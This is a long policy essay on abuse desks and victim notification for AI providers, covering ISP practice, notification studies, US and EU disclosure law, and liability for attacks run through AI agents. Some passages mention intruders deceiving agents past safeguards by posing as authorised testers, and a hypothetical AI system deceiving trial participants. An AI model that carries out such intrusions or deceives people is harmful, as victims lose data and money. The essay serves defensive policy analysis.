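Internet service providers and hosting companies, which run other people's websites, usually learn of abuse from the victim. The victim reports that a certain address is attacking it, and the company has to work out which of its customers was using that address. Much of what happens next rests on custom, with little law behind it. This custom lets victims complain to a company they have no contract with.

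### The path of a complaint

Suppose a clinic's server receives thousands of password guesses from one address. The clinic's technician can look up the address in WHOIS, a set of public registers that list the network responsible for it and usually a contact for complaints. That contact is often a mailbox whose address begins with "abuse@". *Mailbox Names for Common Services, Roles and Functions* (Crocker, 1997) recorded mailbox names like this that were already in use, and specified that an organisation offering a service must support the matching mailbox. The IETF, which sets the internet's technical standards, describes such addresses as recourse for "customers, providers and others" who have trouble with an organisation's internet service, and the clinic falls under "others". But the IETF cannot punish a company that leaves the mailbox unread.

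Many reports come from organisations that collect evidence in bulk. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, looks for compromised machines and sends network operators daily lists of those on their networks. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes how a European internet provider with several million customers uses its list. The provider matches each machine's IP address to a customer, emails the customer and moves the connection into a quarantine called a walled garden. The customer can then reach only 41 permitted sites, such as antivirus tools, webmail and online banks, and any attempt to browse elsewhere leads to a page about the infection.

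Customers can release themselves from quarantine by filling in a form about how they fixed the problem. After two quarantines within 30 days, they have to ask the staff instead. The system has large gaps. Shadowserver's lists contained only about a tenth of the infected devices the researchers saw in their own data, and the provider never quarantined business customers or customers of its cheaper brand.

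*Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012), also known as RFC 6561, is the main written guidance. It advises internet providers on how to deal with infected customer computers, known as bots, which criminals control remotely. Employees of Comcast, an American cable company, wrote it, and the IETF published it as "informational", so it is not binding. M3AAWG, an industry group that works against spam and other abuse, withdrew its own guidance on bots in favour of RFC 6561.

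Some governments help internet providers find infected or vulnerable machines. Since 2019, a Japanese state research institute has tried common passwords on cameras, routers and similar devices across the country, under a scheme called NOTICE. When a password works, the institute gives the device's address to the internet provider, which warns the owner. Japan had to change its law first, because logging in to a stranger's device would otherwise have been a crime.

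Hosting companies are less thorough. For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 24 hosting companies and web agencies. Almost all said they would remove a phishing page or malware once they had evidence of it, and might take the whole site offline. If a report only pointed out a security weakness, they usually just forwarded it to the customer. They considered the website's software the customer's responsibility, and some feared liability if they broke a site while repairing it. One described a unit of about 50 people serving hundreds of thousands of clients.

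Most interviewees said they judged a report more by its evidence, such as server logs, than by who sent it. This is encouraging for a small clinic that has good logs but isn't known to security specialists. But reports from the police, national response teams and established security companies still tended to get faster treatment.

### What makes companies respond

Fear of lawsuits explains only part of this, and American internet providers have had less to fear from copyright claims since the *Cox* decision. Pressure from other companies matters more. Organisations such as Spamhaus publish blocklists of addresses that send spam or malware, and mail servers around the world refuse messages from them. If an internet provider ignores complaints, its addresses may be listed and its honest customers' email blocked. Being listed is serious enough that Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues kept checking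 the blocklists for their own mail server while sending thousands of security warnings for *Hey, You Have a Problem*.

Networks also depend on each other to carry traffic, either for payment or through peering, in which two networks exchange traffic directly. In November 2008 the journalist Brian Krebs took evidence about McColo, a Californian hosting company popular with spammers, to the larger networks that connected it to the internet. They cut it off without involving a court, and the world's spam fell sharply for a while.

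Professional pride is also a motive. The owner of one small hosting company told Stivala and colleagues, "We don't want our machines to attack other machines," but also said that "our infrastructure does not care about phishing". A criminal's page on a customer's website costs the hosting company almost nothing unless someone complains, and a business that sells cheap hosting cannot spend long on each complaint.

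AI providers face much less of this pressure. When a user's agent attacks the clinic, the traffic usually comes from the user's own computer or one he has rented. The clinic can block that address, but it has no connection from the AI provider to refuse, and a blocklist cannot list a model. Large business customers and the press can still embarrass a provider that ignores victims, but only if they hear about the case. Without a rule that requires the first steps, AI providers may therefore not develop a good custom as internet providers did.

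### Do the people warned do anything?

Since the clinic would have to act on a warning itself, experiments with notices help show whether a duty to warn would achieve much. The largest study, *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016), followed 760,935 incidents in which criminals had taken over somebody's website. Google detected the hijackings and sent a direct message with examples of the malicious code to owners who had registered with its Search Console service. In other cases, it only put warnings in its search results, or combined those with browser warnings and an email to the site's registered contact. Owners who got the direct message were far more likely to clean up their sites.

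Every site in the study received some kind of warning, so the researchers could not measure what would have happened without one. Owners who register with Search Console may also be more competent than others. To check this, Li and colleagues compared unregistered owners with registered owners who had received no direct message because of how Google's detection systems worked. After two weeks, the registered owners' cleanup rate was only about four percentage points higher, so most of the benefit probably came from the message.

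Çetin and colleagues ran a randomised trial with customers of a European internet provider whose cameras, storage drives or similar devices were infected with Mirai, malware that uses infected devices to attack others. The researchers put 40 customers in quarantine with an emailed explanation, sent 40 only the email, and left 43 alone for two weeks. Quarantine helped clear infections, but the email made no detectable difference. Many infections disappeared in all three groups, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai. With about 40 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit from email, and the result for quarantine was only just statistically significant.

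| Study | Recipients | Fixed after notice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Owners of hijacked sites that infected visitors | 82.4% after a direct message | 54.6% with browser and search warnings and an email to the registered contact |
| Li and colleagues | Owners of hijacked sites used for scams or hidden redirects | 76.8% after a direct message | 43.4% with a search warning only |
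| Çetin and colleagues | Home internet customers with infected devices | 92% after quarantine, 77% after email | 74% with no notice |
| *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* | Owners of misconfigured websites | 56.6% across all kinds of notice | 9.2% with no notice |
| Lone and colleagues | Network operators | No significant effect from any kind of notice | Some operators fixed the flaw without notice |

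The last row comes from *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022). The trial covered 2,320 operators whose networks let attackers send traffic with a forged return address, which helps them flood a victim elsewhere. The researchers tried private emails, public mailing lists and messages through national response teams, and some of the messages appealed to fairness or compared the operator with other networks. In Brazil, a response team that operators already trusted sent the notices itself. None of these approaches got more operators to fix the flaw than sending nothing did. An earlier study had credited similar notices with a large improvement, but it had no control group, and operators may have been fixing the flaw at that rate anyway.

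The operators themselves blamed a lack of time and expertise. They also had little to gain, because the forged traffic hurts other people's networks, but this cannot be the full explanation. Lone and colleagues cite an earlier quarantine study in which about 87 per cent of customers fixed devices that endangered only others. Those customers wanted their internet connection back, though, and nobody could quarantine a network operator.

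A notice also has to reach somebody. Stock and colleagues tried to report flaws in tens of thousands of websites by writing to registered contacts, hosting companies, response teams and standard addresses such as abuse@. They could confirm delivery of only 5.8 per cent of their 35,832 reports. For half of the WordPress sites they contacted through standard addresses, every message bounced. The five hosting companies with the most sites in the study opened none of the reports. But when a site's owner did read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40 per cent.

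*Make notifications great again* found the same pattern with operators of nameservers, which translate website names into addresses. Contact details were hard to find in bulk, but notices clearly helped once they arrived. Writing to the operators worked better than asking their customers to pressure them, although the customers should have had the stronger motive. An AI provider should therefore write directly to the clinic where it can, even if the clinic's hosting company is easier to find.

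National response teams can help with the addresses. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports on campaigns about another nameserver flaw. One campaign went to 168 national teams and included a link to statistics that let each team compare itself with the others. By the end, 98 per cent of the vulnerable domains and 54 per cent of the vulnerable nameservers were safe, though some of those repairs would presumably have happened anyway. About 2 per cent of the teams replied that the matter was outside their mandate.

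The sender and the wording matter as well. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* describes a randomised experiment with 4,754 websites. When a legal research group sent owners a paper letter presenting a fault on their site as a breach of the law, 76.3 per cent fixed it. When computer scientists sent an email presenting the same fault as a privacy problem, 33.9 per cent did. A letter takes days to arrive, which is too slow when an intruder is copying records, but a phone call might be as hard to ignore.

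The clinic resembles the website owners more than the network operators, because it is itself in danger and probably doesn't know it. Li and colleagues cite a survey of more than 600 owners of hijacked sites, in which only 6 per cent had discovered the problem through their own monitoring. In Li's own study, more than 12 per cent of the sites were hijacked again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the malicious code but not fixed the original weakness. An AI provider's logs may show how the intruder got in, and that detail could prevent a second break-in.

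### Warnings to people under attack

Some technology companies already warn the targets of state-backed hackers. Google has done so since 2012 and sent more than 50,000 warnings in the first ten months of 2021. Microsoft said in 2019 that it had notified nearly 10,000 customers in the previous year. Apple has warned iPhone users in more than 150 countries since 2021, mostly about spyware that companies sell to governments. WhatsApp told about 1,400 people in 2019 that they had been targeted with spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, and told about 90 people in 2025 that they had been targeted with another company's spyware.

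Google and Apple reveal little about how they detect attacks. Google sends its warnings in batches, some time after the attempts, so that the hackers cannot tell which attempt it noticed. Apple withholds its evidence for a similar reason and refers people to a helpline run by the digital rights group Access Now. A journalist can act on such a warning by updating her phone and asking for help, but a clinic also needs to know which of its servers to check.

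All four companies are writing to their own users, whereas the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns organisations that may never have dealt with it. Criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, often spend time inside a network before they attack. Since late 2022, CISA has gathered tips about such intrusions, mainly from security companies and researchers, and alerted the networks' owners. SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts* reported that many of the first 60 or so organisations that CISA alerted stopped the attack before the criminals could steal or encrypt anything.

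CISA sent over 1,200 pre-ransomware warnings in 2023 and over 2,100 in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By August 2025 the total was 4,300, including warnings passed to at least 60 foreign governments. *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* (DeGrazia) reports CISA's estimate that the programme may have prevented $9 billion in damage. That estimate, about $2 million per warning, depends on CISA's own assumptions about what the criminals would have done. A separate CISA programme, which warns organisations about weaknesses ransomware gangs could exploit, sent 1,754 notices in 2023, according to *CISA Helps Critical Infrastructure Organizations Prevent Ransomware Attacks Through Pilot Program* (Edwards, 2024).

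One employee, David Stern, sent all of CISA's early ransomware warnings, about eight every working day in 2024. He resigned in December 2025 after the government ordered him to move to another agency or leave. CISA said the programme was continuing, but people who knew it told Cybersecurity Dive that it had depended on researchers' trust in Stern. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026), published in October, described CISA as still recovering from major cuts to its workforce.

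The programme shows that warning strangers early is feasible with few staff, since one person managed thousands of warnings using other people's evidence. An AI provider could supply the same kind of tip from its logs. But CISA's staffing troubles are a good reason not to let a provider meet its duty by telling only a national agency.

### An abuse desk for AI providers

In the cases so far, the provider starts the process, but an abuse desk would also let a victim start it. Suppose the clinic discovers that someone copied its patient database two weeks earlier, and the commands left on its server look like the work of an AI agent. The clinic would send the provider the names and IP addresses of its servers, the times of the break-in, the IP address the intruder connected from and some of the commands. It would ask whether any of this matches the provider's logs.

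AI companies already take reports about harmful output and about security flaws in their own products, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have abuse desks for attacks that come from their cloud services. But those channels serve other purposes, and the traces on the clinic's server point to the user's machine, not to the company that ran the model. A security firm with contacts can reach the AI company, as Gambit reached OpenAI about the Mexican intrusions. A clinic's message might end up in a general support queue, much as OpenAI's warning to Services Australia sat in an inbox for public tips.

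The provider would first search for the clinic's server names and addresses. Finding one shows only that a user mentioned the clinic. But if the model produced an unusual command at 02:14:07 and the clinic's server ran it two seconds later, coincidence is very unlikely. A match on a common command proves little by itself, because thousands of programmers use such commands every hour. If the intruder connected to the provider from the same address he used to attack the clinic, that is good evidence, but the lack of a match means little, because he may have attacked through another machine.

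The provider should say whether it found a strong match, a possible match or no match, or had no records to search. The last two are easy to confuse when the user's contract ruled out keeping records or a cloud company resold the model. A provider that reports no match should therefore say which records it searched and for which dates, and name any other company that may hold the rest.

Impostors are a serious risk. The intruder could pose as the clinic to find out whether the provider has noticed him. A stalker could claim to be a victim to learn what a former partner has been typing, and a government could do the same to a dissident. The provider could ask the sender to place a code on the clinic's website, which proves that the sender controls the site. But an intruder may control it too, so in serious cases an employee should also phone the clinic on a number from an independent source,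 or ask the national response team to vouch for it. Until the provider has verified a sender, it should send the same acknowledgement it sends everyone, whatever is in the logs. Even after verifying the clinic, the provider should answer questions only about the clinic's own systems, and should not share the user's name or unrelated conversations.

Verifying a sender takes time, and OpenAI normally deletes its API logs after 30 days. In the example, the clinic writes on the fourteenth day, so the relevant records will be deleted in about 16 days. The desk should preserve any records that seem to match as soon as the report arrives, before verifying the sender. If the attack is continuing, the provider should also review the suspected account immediately, since it can stop its own model without telling the sender anything. A reasonable target would be to verify the clinic on the same day in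 an emergency, give a first answer within 24 hours of verification, and send the detailed evidence within a week.

Staff could handle a fair number of such requests, but hosting companies' experience suggests that they would also get spam and vague accusations. The desk could prioritize reports that include times, server names and logs. It should not reject the others outright, because a small charity may not know how to extract a log. An employee could help the charity find the two or three details needed for a search.

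The clinic would often not know which provider to ask. A clearing house modelled on Shadowserver could accept one report and pass it to all the large providers, including the cloud companies that resell models. It might also have combined Anthropic's and OpenAI's evidence about the Mexican intrusions. To avoid telling every provider about the clinic's break-in, the clearing house could send hashes of the server names, and each provider could compare them with hashes of the names in its logs. This would only partly protect the clinic's privacy, because a curious employee could hash the names of well-known clinics and look for a match. The providers would have to agree not to do that, and the clearing house would need the power to exclude any that did.

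## What a provider may lawfully tell a victim

An abuse desk can answer the clinic's questions only if the law lets the provider disclose what is in its logs. In the United States, a 1986 privacy statute may forbid a provider to reveal what a user typed, even to the organisation the user was attacking. A 2015 law on sharing threat data overrides any such ban for most of the information in an intrusion warning, but Congress keeps renewing that law for only a few months at a time. European law permits warnings more readily but restricts what the provider may say about the user.

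### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act to protect messages that companies hold for their customers. It covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer storage or processing to the public over a network. The Congressional Research Service (2022) gives phone companies, email providers and social networks as examples of electronic communication services. One company can be both. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) cites a court that treated Facebook as an electronic communication service for unopened messages and a remote computing service for opened ones.

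Neither kind of company may knowingly reveal the contents of a customer's communications to anyone unless an exception applies. Contents include the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, so even a summary can break the rule. If the man typed the clinic's web address into his prompt, telling the clinic that somebody instructed a model to break into it arguably reveals what he wrote. Names, payment details and connection times are not contents, and the Act (text on FindLaw) has separate rules for them.

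| | To the clinic | To an American public authority |
|---|---|---|
| What the user typed and the model answered | Forbidden unless an exception applies, such as consent | Allowed in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury; otherwise usually requires a warrant |
| The user's name, payment details and connection records | Allowed | Allowed in the same kind of emergency; otherwise usually requires a subpoena or court order |

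A provider could therefore give the clinic the man's name but could not tell it what he did. This odd result arises because Congress was thinking mainly about government searches, not warnings to victims.

The emergency exception is of little help to the clinic, because it permits disclosure only to a government body and the theft of patient records rarely threatens anyone's life. It matters more in cases of violence. The provider must believe in good faith that the danger requires disclosure "without delay", which resembles the "credible and imminent" planning that OpenAI looked for in June 2025. A company that assumed the Act covered its chats would have had a reason to set its threshold there. The Act defines a government body as an American one, so on a literal reading, OpenAI could have given the Canadian police Van Rootselaar's name but would have had to send her chats through an American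 agency such as the FBI.

### Does the Act cover conversations with an AI?

Congress wrote these definitions long before chatbots existed, but Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) argues that they still fit. For over 20 years, courts have accepted that data sent between a browser and a website is an electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. A federal agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's records, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have just reused an old form. OpenAI also requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives users' content to the police. An article in *Colorado Lawyer* also concludes that the Act probably applies, but cites no reported decision because it found none. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, specialists at a 2026 privacy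 conference thought many chatbots were probably covered, but warned that a court could disagree because the definitions are outdated.

The Act's wording also supports the other side. It protects content that a remote computing service holds solely to store or process for the customer, provided the company has no authority to access it for other purposes. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a California appeal court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could use customers' information for their own business. EFF, a digital rights group, urged the state's supreme court to overrule the decision, and federal judges need not follow it. But the reasoning would apply to an AI provider that reads chats to catch misuse or trains its models on them. The provider that found the attack on the clinic would then be free to report it, because its monitoring would take it outside the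 Act. A business with a zero-retention contract might keep more protection than an ordinary ChatGPT user.

A federal judge considered the Act when OpenAI asked to keep Van Rootselaar's chats under seal. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Corley refused on 3 December, partly because OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI also cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the province nor the police had asked for secrecy. Corley allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice on making explosives and other weapons.

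The ruling does not go as far as *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), which concludes that a company can disclose chats "in their sole discretion". OpenAI had to justify secrecy for documents already before a court, and it failed. Corley did not hold that the Act can never cover ChatGPT, and did not need to decide what a company may send to a stranger who has not sued anyone. A provider with a better argument might persuade another judge, but one that refuses to warn victims because of the Act is now relying on a reading that OpenAI could not establish in court.

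A state judge has already ordered OpenAI to give chats to a victim's lawyers. In the stalking suit against the company, the plaintiff's *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the court to order OpenAI to tell her if the user tried to return and to notify any other potential victims identified in his chats. Her lawyers say OpenAI suspended the account but refused her other requests, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Harold Kahn told OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs by 17 April. That order is hard to reconcile with the view that the Act covers chats, because it has no exception for civil lawsuits. The deadline fell eight days after she sued, which is fast for a court, but somebody who fears an attack may need the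 information sooner.

### Warning the clinic even if the Act applies

Consent is the most promising exception. In August OpenAI defended a privacy suit by arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If courts accept that argument, the same terms might permit warnings to victims. A provider could remove most of the doubt by adding to its terms that it may warn anyone a user attacks. When the attacker is using a bank's stolen key, the provider can ask the bank for consent, because the bank is the subscriber and a remote computing service needs only its subscriber's consent.

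The Act also allows disclosure if a message's recipient consents. A provider could argue that it is the recipient of every prompt, so it can consent to its own disclosures. A court would probably resist this argument because it would leave chatbot users with almost no protection. Another exception lets a provider disclose a message's contents to protect its own rights or property. This might cover telling another AI company about a thief who is running up bills on stolen keys, but it fits a warning to the clinic less well, since that would mainly protect the clinic rather than the provider.

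### The 2015 law on sharing threat data

While it is in force, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 largely determines what a provider may tell the victim of an intrusion. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" for security purposes "notwithstanding any other provision of law", and so overrides the Stored Communications Act. Indicators include signs that someone is probing a network, the weakness an intruder used, and a description of the data taken. Before sharing them, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. A company that follows the rules is not liable for sharing. The Act also protects companies from antitrust claims over such exchanges, so Anthropic and OpenAI could have compared their records of the Mexican intrusions without worrying about those claims.

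The protection does not cover threats of violence or sexual images. It also excludes direct sharing with foreign governments, so it would not have protected a warning from Anthropic to Mexico's tax authority. Anthropic could have sent the warning through the American cybersecurity agency, which already passes warnings abroad. Although the law protects some sharing, it expressly creates no duty to share anything or warn anyone.

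The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The latest stopgap runs until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other businesses want an extension to 2035, but Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech. Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reports that a House bill introduced on 8 December would provide another short extension.

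Warnings that companies have already sent stay protected if the law lapses. But a provider that discovered an attack after the law expired would have to rely on the exceptions in the 1986 Act. If Congress required providers to notify victims, it should permanently permit those warnings in the same statute.

### Warnings under European law

Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for disclosing personal data. Information that could identify the man is personal data, but the clinic's name is not, because the clinic is an organisation. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that an IP address can be personal data if whoever holds it can lawfully find out whose it is.

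The natural basis for a warning is Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows disclosure necessary for the legitimate interests of the provider or a third party, unless the user's interests outweigh them. The clinic clearly has such an interest. The regulation's preamble also recognises network security and reporting possible crimes to the authorities as legitimate interests. An attacker's wish to go undetected should count for little against these, but the provider has to consider that the user may be an authorised tester. If someone's life is in danger, the provider can rely on a separate basis for protecting vital interests.

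Even with a valid basis, the provider may disclose only what the purpose requires, under the data minimisation principle in Article 5. The clinic can block an address and search its servers without knowing the man's name. Article 10 is stricter about data on criminal offences, which a company may generally process only under official control or where a law specifically authorises it. An email telling the clinic that a named man had hacked it could break this rule even if the claim were true. The provider should therefore give the name to the police or withhold it until a court orders its disclosure.

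The user also has rights over what the provider shares. In 2023 the same court held that people are generally entitled to know the specific recipients of their data. An attacker could use this right to find out whether the provider had warned the clinic. National law may let the provider withhold the answer to protect an investigation, so its staff should check before replying. The user can also object to the disclosure, but the provider may override the objection on compelling grounds. The provider should state in its privacy policy, before any attack, that it may share data with organisations its users target.

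### When a lawful warning could do harm

The police may ask a provider to stay silent while they watch an intruder, but an informal request usually does not bind the provider. An American court can forbid a provider to reveal that it has received a warrant. As the Stored Communications Act is worded, such an order covers the warrant, not the attack, so the provider could still warn the clinic without mentioning the police. The provider would be wise to ask the judge to confirm this first.

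If the provider bans the man's account, he will know someone has noticed and may rush to copy more files by hand or delete the evidence. So the provider should have its warning ready before it stops the agent, and phone the clinic within minutes of doing so. It should not leave the agent running to avoid alerting him, because its own model would continue the theft.

Some suspected intruders will be authorised testers. Managers sometimes keep a test secret from the clinic's technicians to see how they react, so the provider should ask whoever is responsible for security whether the clinic commissioned a test. Describing the activity without naming or accusing anyone also reduces the risk of a libel claim.

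A national response team can be the wrong body to notify if its government is behind the attack or might exploit the same weakness elsewhere. The provider might instead approach the victim's parent company abroad. American sanctions may require the provider to get a licence before giving technical help to certain foreign organisations.

If the intruder may be reading the clinic's email, the provider should phone the clinic and agree on a safe channel before sending any details. If nobody answers, the national team may be able to send someone.

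### Sorting one log entry

Suppose the provider's record of the attack on the clinic contains the items below. Some of the record is private, but the provider does not have to withhold all of it for that reason.

| Item in the log | Who should receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's server, records.clinic.example | The clinic, at once | Staff need to know which machine to check |
| Activity from 02:14 to 04:09 UTC on 3 March | The clinic, at once | Staff can find the same events in their own logs |
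| Indicators of compromise: a rented server's address and the name of a file left behind | The clinic, at once | Staff can block the address and search for the file |
| The model's statement that it copied 4,000 patient records | The clinic, at once, marked as unconfirmed and without the records | The clinic may have to notify patients, but the model may be wrong |
| A weakness in software that many clinics use | The clinic and the national response team | The team can alert the software's maker and other clinics |
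| Two other organisations targeted in the same session | The national response team, unless the provider has reliable contacts for them | They need warnings too, but the clinic has no need to know about them |
| The account holder's name, email address and payment card | The police or the clinic's lawyers, through legal process | The account holder may be the victim of a stolen key |
| The man's remarks to the model about his debts and health | Nobody without legal process | They do not help the clinic defend itself |

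The provider needs to use some judgement before disclosing the IP address. A rented server's address is an ordinary indicator, but a home connection's address could lead the clinic to the man's home, or to an innocent neighbour whose wireless network he used. For a home connection, the provider could ask the clinic which addresses appear in its logs and confirm only a match.

The first message, sent once the provider has found a safe contact, could be short:

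> On 3 March, between 02:14 and 04:09 UTC, someone used our AI model to run commands on records.clinic.example. The activity involved the address 203.0.113.24. The model's output indicates that it copied about 4,000 patient records, but we have not confirmed this. Please block this address and check the server today. If you commissioned a security test, please let us know. To verify this message, call the national response team and quote case 4471.

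For an American clinic, the 2015 law would protect nearly all of this while it remains in force. If it had lapsed, describing what the model did would be the riskiest part under the 1986 Act. The provider could then send only the server's address and the times, and ask the clinic to check for intruders, while it sought consent to say more. Even that message might reveal some of the man's prompt, though much less of it.

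The case number would also help the clinic find out who attacked it. The 1986 Act lets a provider give a private party the account holder's name without a court order, but if the clinic seeks an order, the court can first check that it has a genuine claim. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil requests for user data only if they come from, or go through, a California court, and directs requests about most European users to its Irish company. It warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name or IP address alone. A case number linked to the account would let OpenAI find it without revealing whose account it is.

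A judge can also limit what the clinic's lawyers receive. In litigation over ChatGPT logs, the court preferred to remove users' identities and restrict access rather than withhold the logs, according to National Law Review. But OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data in a civil case, so the clinic's request could alert the man. If he might destroy evidence, the clinic should go to the police first, because they can ask a judge to keep their warrant secret.

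## Who should pay: negligence, strict liability, funds and immunity

A victim that learns which model its attacker used still bears its own losses unless the law makes somebody else pay. The attacker should pay, but many hackers are never caught and others have no money. The loss then falls on the provider, an insurer, a common fund or the victim. Applying each proposal to the same loss makes them easier to compare.

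Suppose an intruder breaks into a hospital's computer systems and costs it $10 million. He wrecks $1 million of scanning equipment, and the hospital loses another $1 million in income while the scanners are out of use. It loses $4 million more because its booking system is down, and spends $4 million on investigators, lawyers and letters to patients. Nobody finds the intruder. He used Provider B's model to learn which of the hospital's programs was out of date, though a free security tool would also have shown him this. After failing for a month with ordinary tools, he had an agent running on Provider A's model carry out the break-in.

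A's classifier raised a serious flag on the first night, and nobody opened it for three days. If a reviewer had opened it the next morning and stopped the agent, the hospital would have lost only $3 million, all of it on investigators, lawyers and letters. The hospital was careless too, because it had ignored a warning to update the program.

### Negligence

Negligence is the rule most likely to apply in an American court today, but it probably would not help the hospital, even if Section 230 did not block the claim. The unread flag is good evidence of carelessness. But under the economic-loss rule, a careless stranger generally does not have to pay for purely financial harm. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with two famous cases. In one, accountants prepared a careless audit, and a lender that relied on it could not recover its losses from them. In the other, a dry dock dropped a steamboat's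 propeller, and the company that had hired the boat could not recover for losing the use of it, because it did not own the boat. Judges fear that without this rule, one mistake could make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people.

A claimant can, however, recover financial loss that follows from damage to its own property. The hospital could therefore claim for the scanners and for the income it lost while they were out of use, $2 million in all. The other $8 million would probably not be recoverable. A court might treat wiped files as damaged property, but copying files leaves the originals intact. A firm that loses only secrets, customers and working time to a hacker may therefore have no claim, however careless the provider was.

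Ramakrishnan calls gaps like this "remedial black holes" and suggests that courts widen the developer's duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them, and would be liable for the financial harm if they failed. At present, a company whose AI sales agent defrauds customers is generally not liable for their financial losses. New York's highest court took a step towards a wider duty in 2023, when it let a victim of fraud sue an investment bank for financial losses because the bank had reason to know that its employee might cheat people.

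The proposal mainly concerns models that misbehave on their own. Ramakrishnan would not extend it to everyone who enables a fraud, since a programming teacher would then be responsible for a pupil's crimes. The hospital's case falls in between, because the intruder chose the crime but A's agent carried it out. A human hacker who did the same work for a client would be a criminal. A could argue that the intruder deceived the agent, perhaps by calling the attack an authorised test, as the attacker in Mexico did. A human tester who honestly believed this might commit no crime. But the argument is weaker after the first night, because A's own classifier had by then flagged the activity as serious.

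Ramakrishnan's second proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the victim could put the case to a jury without expert evidence of what the developer did wrong. Independent experts may be hard to find because many experts used to work for the large AI companies or depend on them for access to models. An agent that carries out a thief's orders has in one sense worked as designed, so Ramakrishnan suggests treating a breach of outsiders' clear safety expectations as a malfunction. A hospital, for example, can reasonably expect that a commercial model will not attack it. The argument is less convincing if the thief needed weeks of trickery to get past the safeguards.

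The law already gives victims some help in proving that a failure to warn caused their harm. American courts often presume that people would have followed a warning if the defendant had given one. A could try to rebut this presumption by pointing out that the hospital had ignored the last warning it received. Courts also tend to accept weaker evidence of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong.

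Legislatures could authorize extra damages, as Ramakrishnan suggests, when a developer wrongfully harms someone and has not discovered and disclosed the incident. Telling the public or the government would satisfy this proposal, but a legislature could easily require the developer to tell the victim as well.

### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks negligence law lets AI companies off too easily. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he supposes that OpenAI does all the standard testing before it releases a model, and that someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge scam. OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail, because courts ask whether a company skipped a known precaution and rarely ask whether it should have gone ahead at all. Weil would treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite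 or keeping a tiger, where the person who creates the danger pays for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution.

Ramakrishnan replies that a decision to release a product can itself be negligent. A drug company can be liable for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. In 1951 Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's highest court, said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, although a jury might hesitate to find that releasing a model was negligent when millions of people use it harmlessly.

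Weil's more distinctive proposal, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is to use punitive damages in smaller cases to charge companies for the risk of disasters so large that no company could pay for them. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that part of such awards could go into an AI safety fund.

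The sum is right only if every decision to take such a risk leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten did, companies would pay an average of $200 million for each $2 billion risk. Weil accepts that punitive damages work only if small disasters are much more common than large ones. American courts also generally reserve these damages for malice or recklessness, so Weil's plan would need a change in the law.

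Ramakrishnan argues that bankruptcy is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under ordinary strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care by choosing the safer release. Weil's punitive damages could also give it a financial reason to do so.

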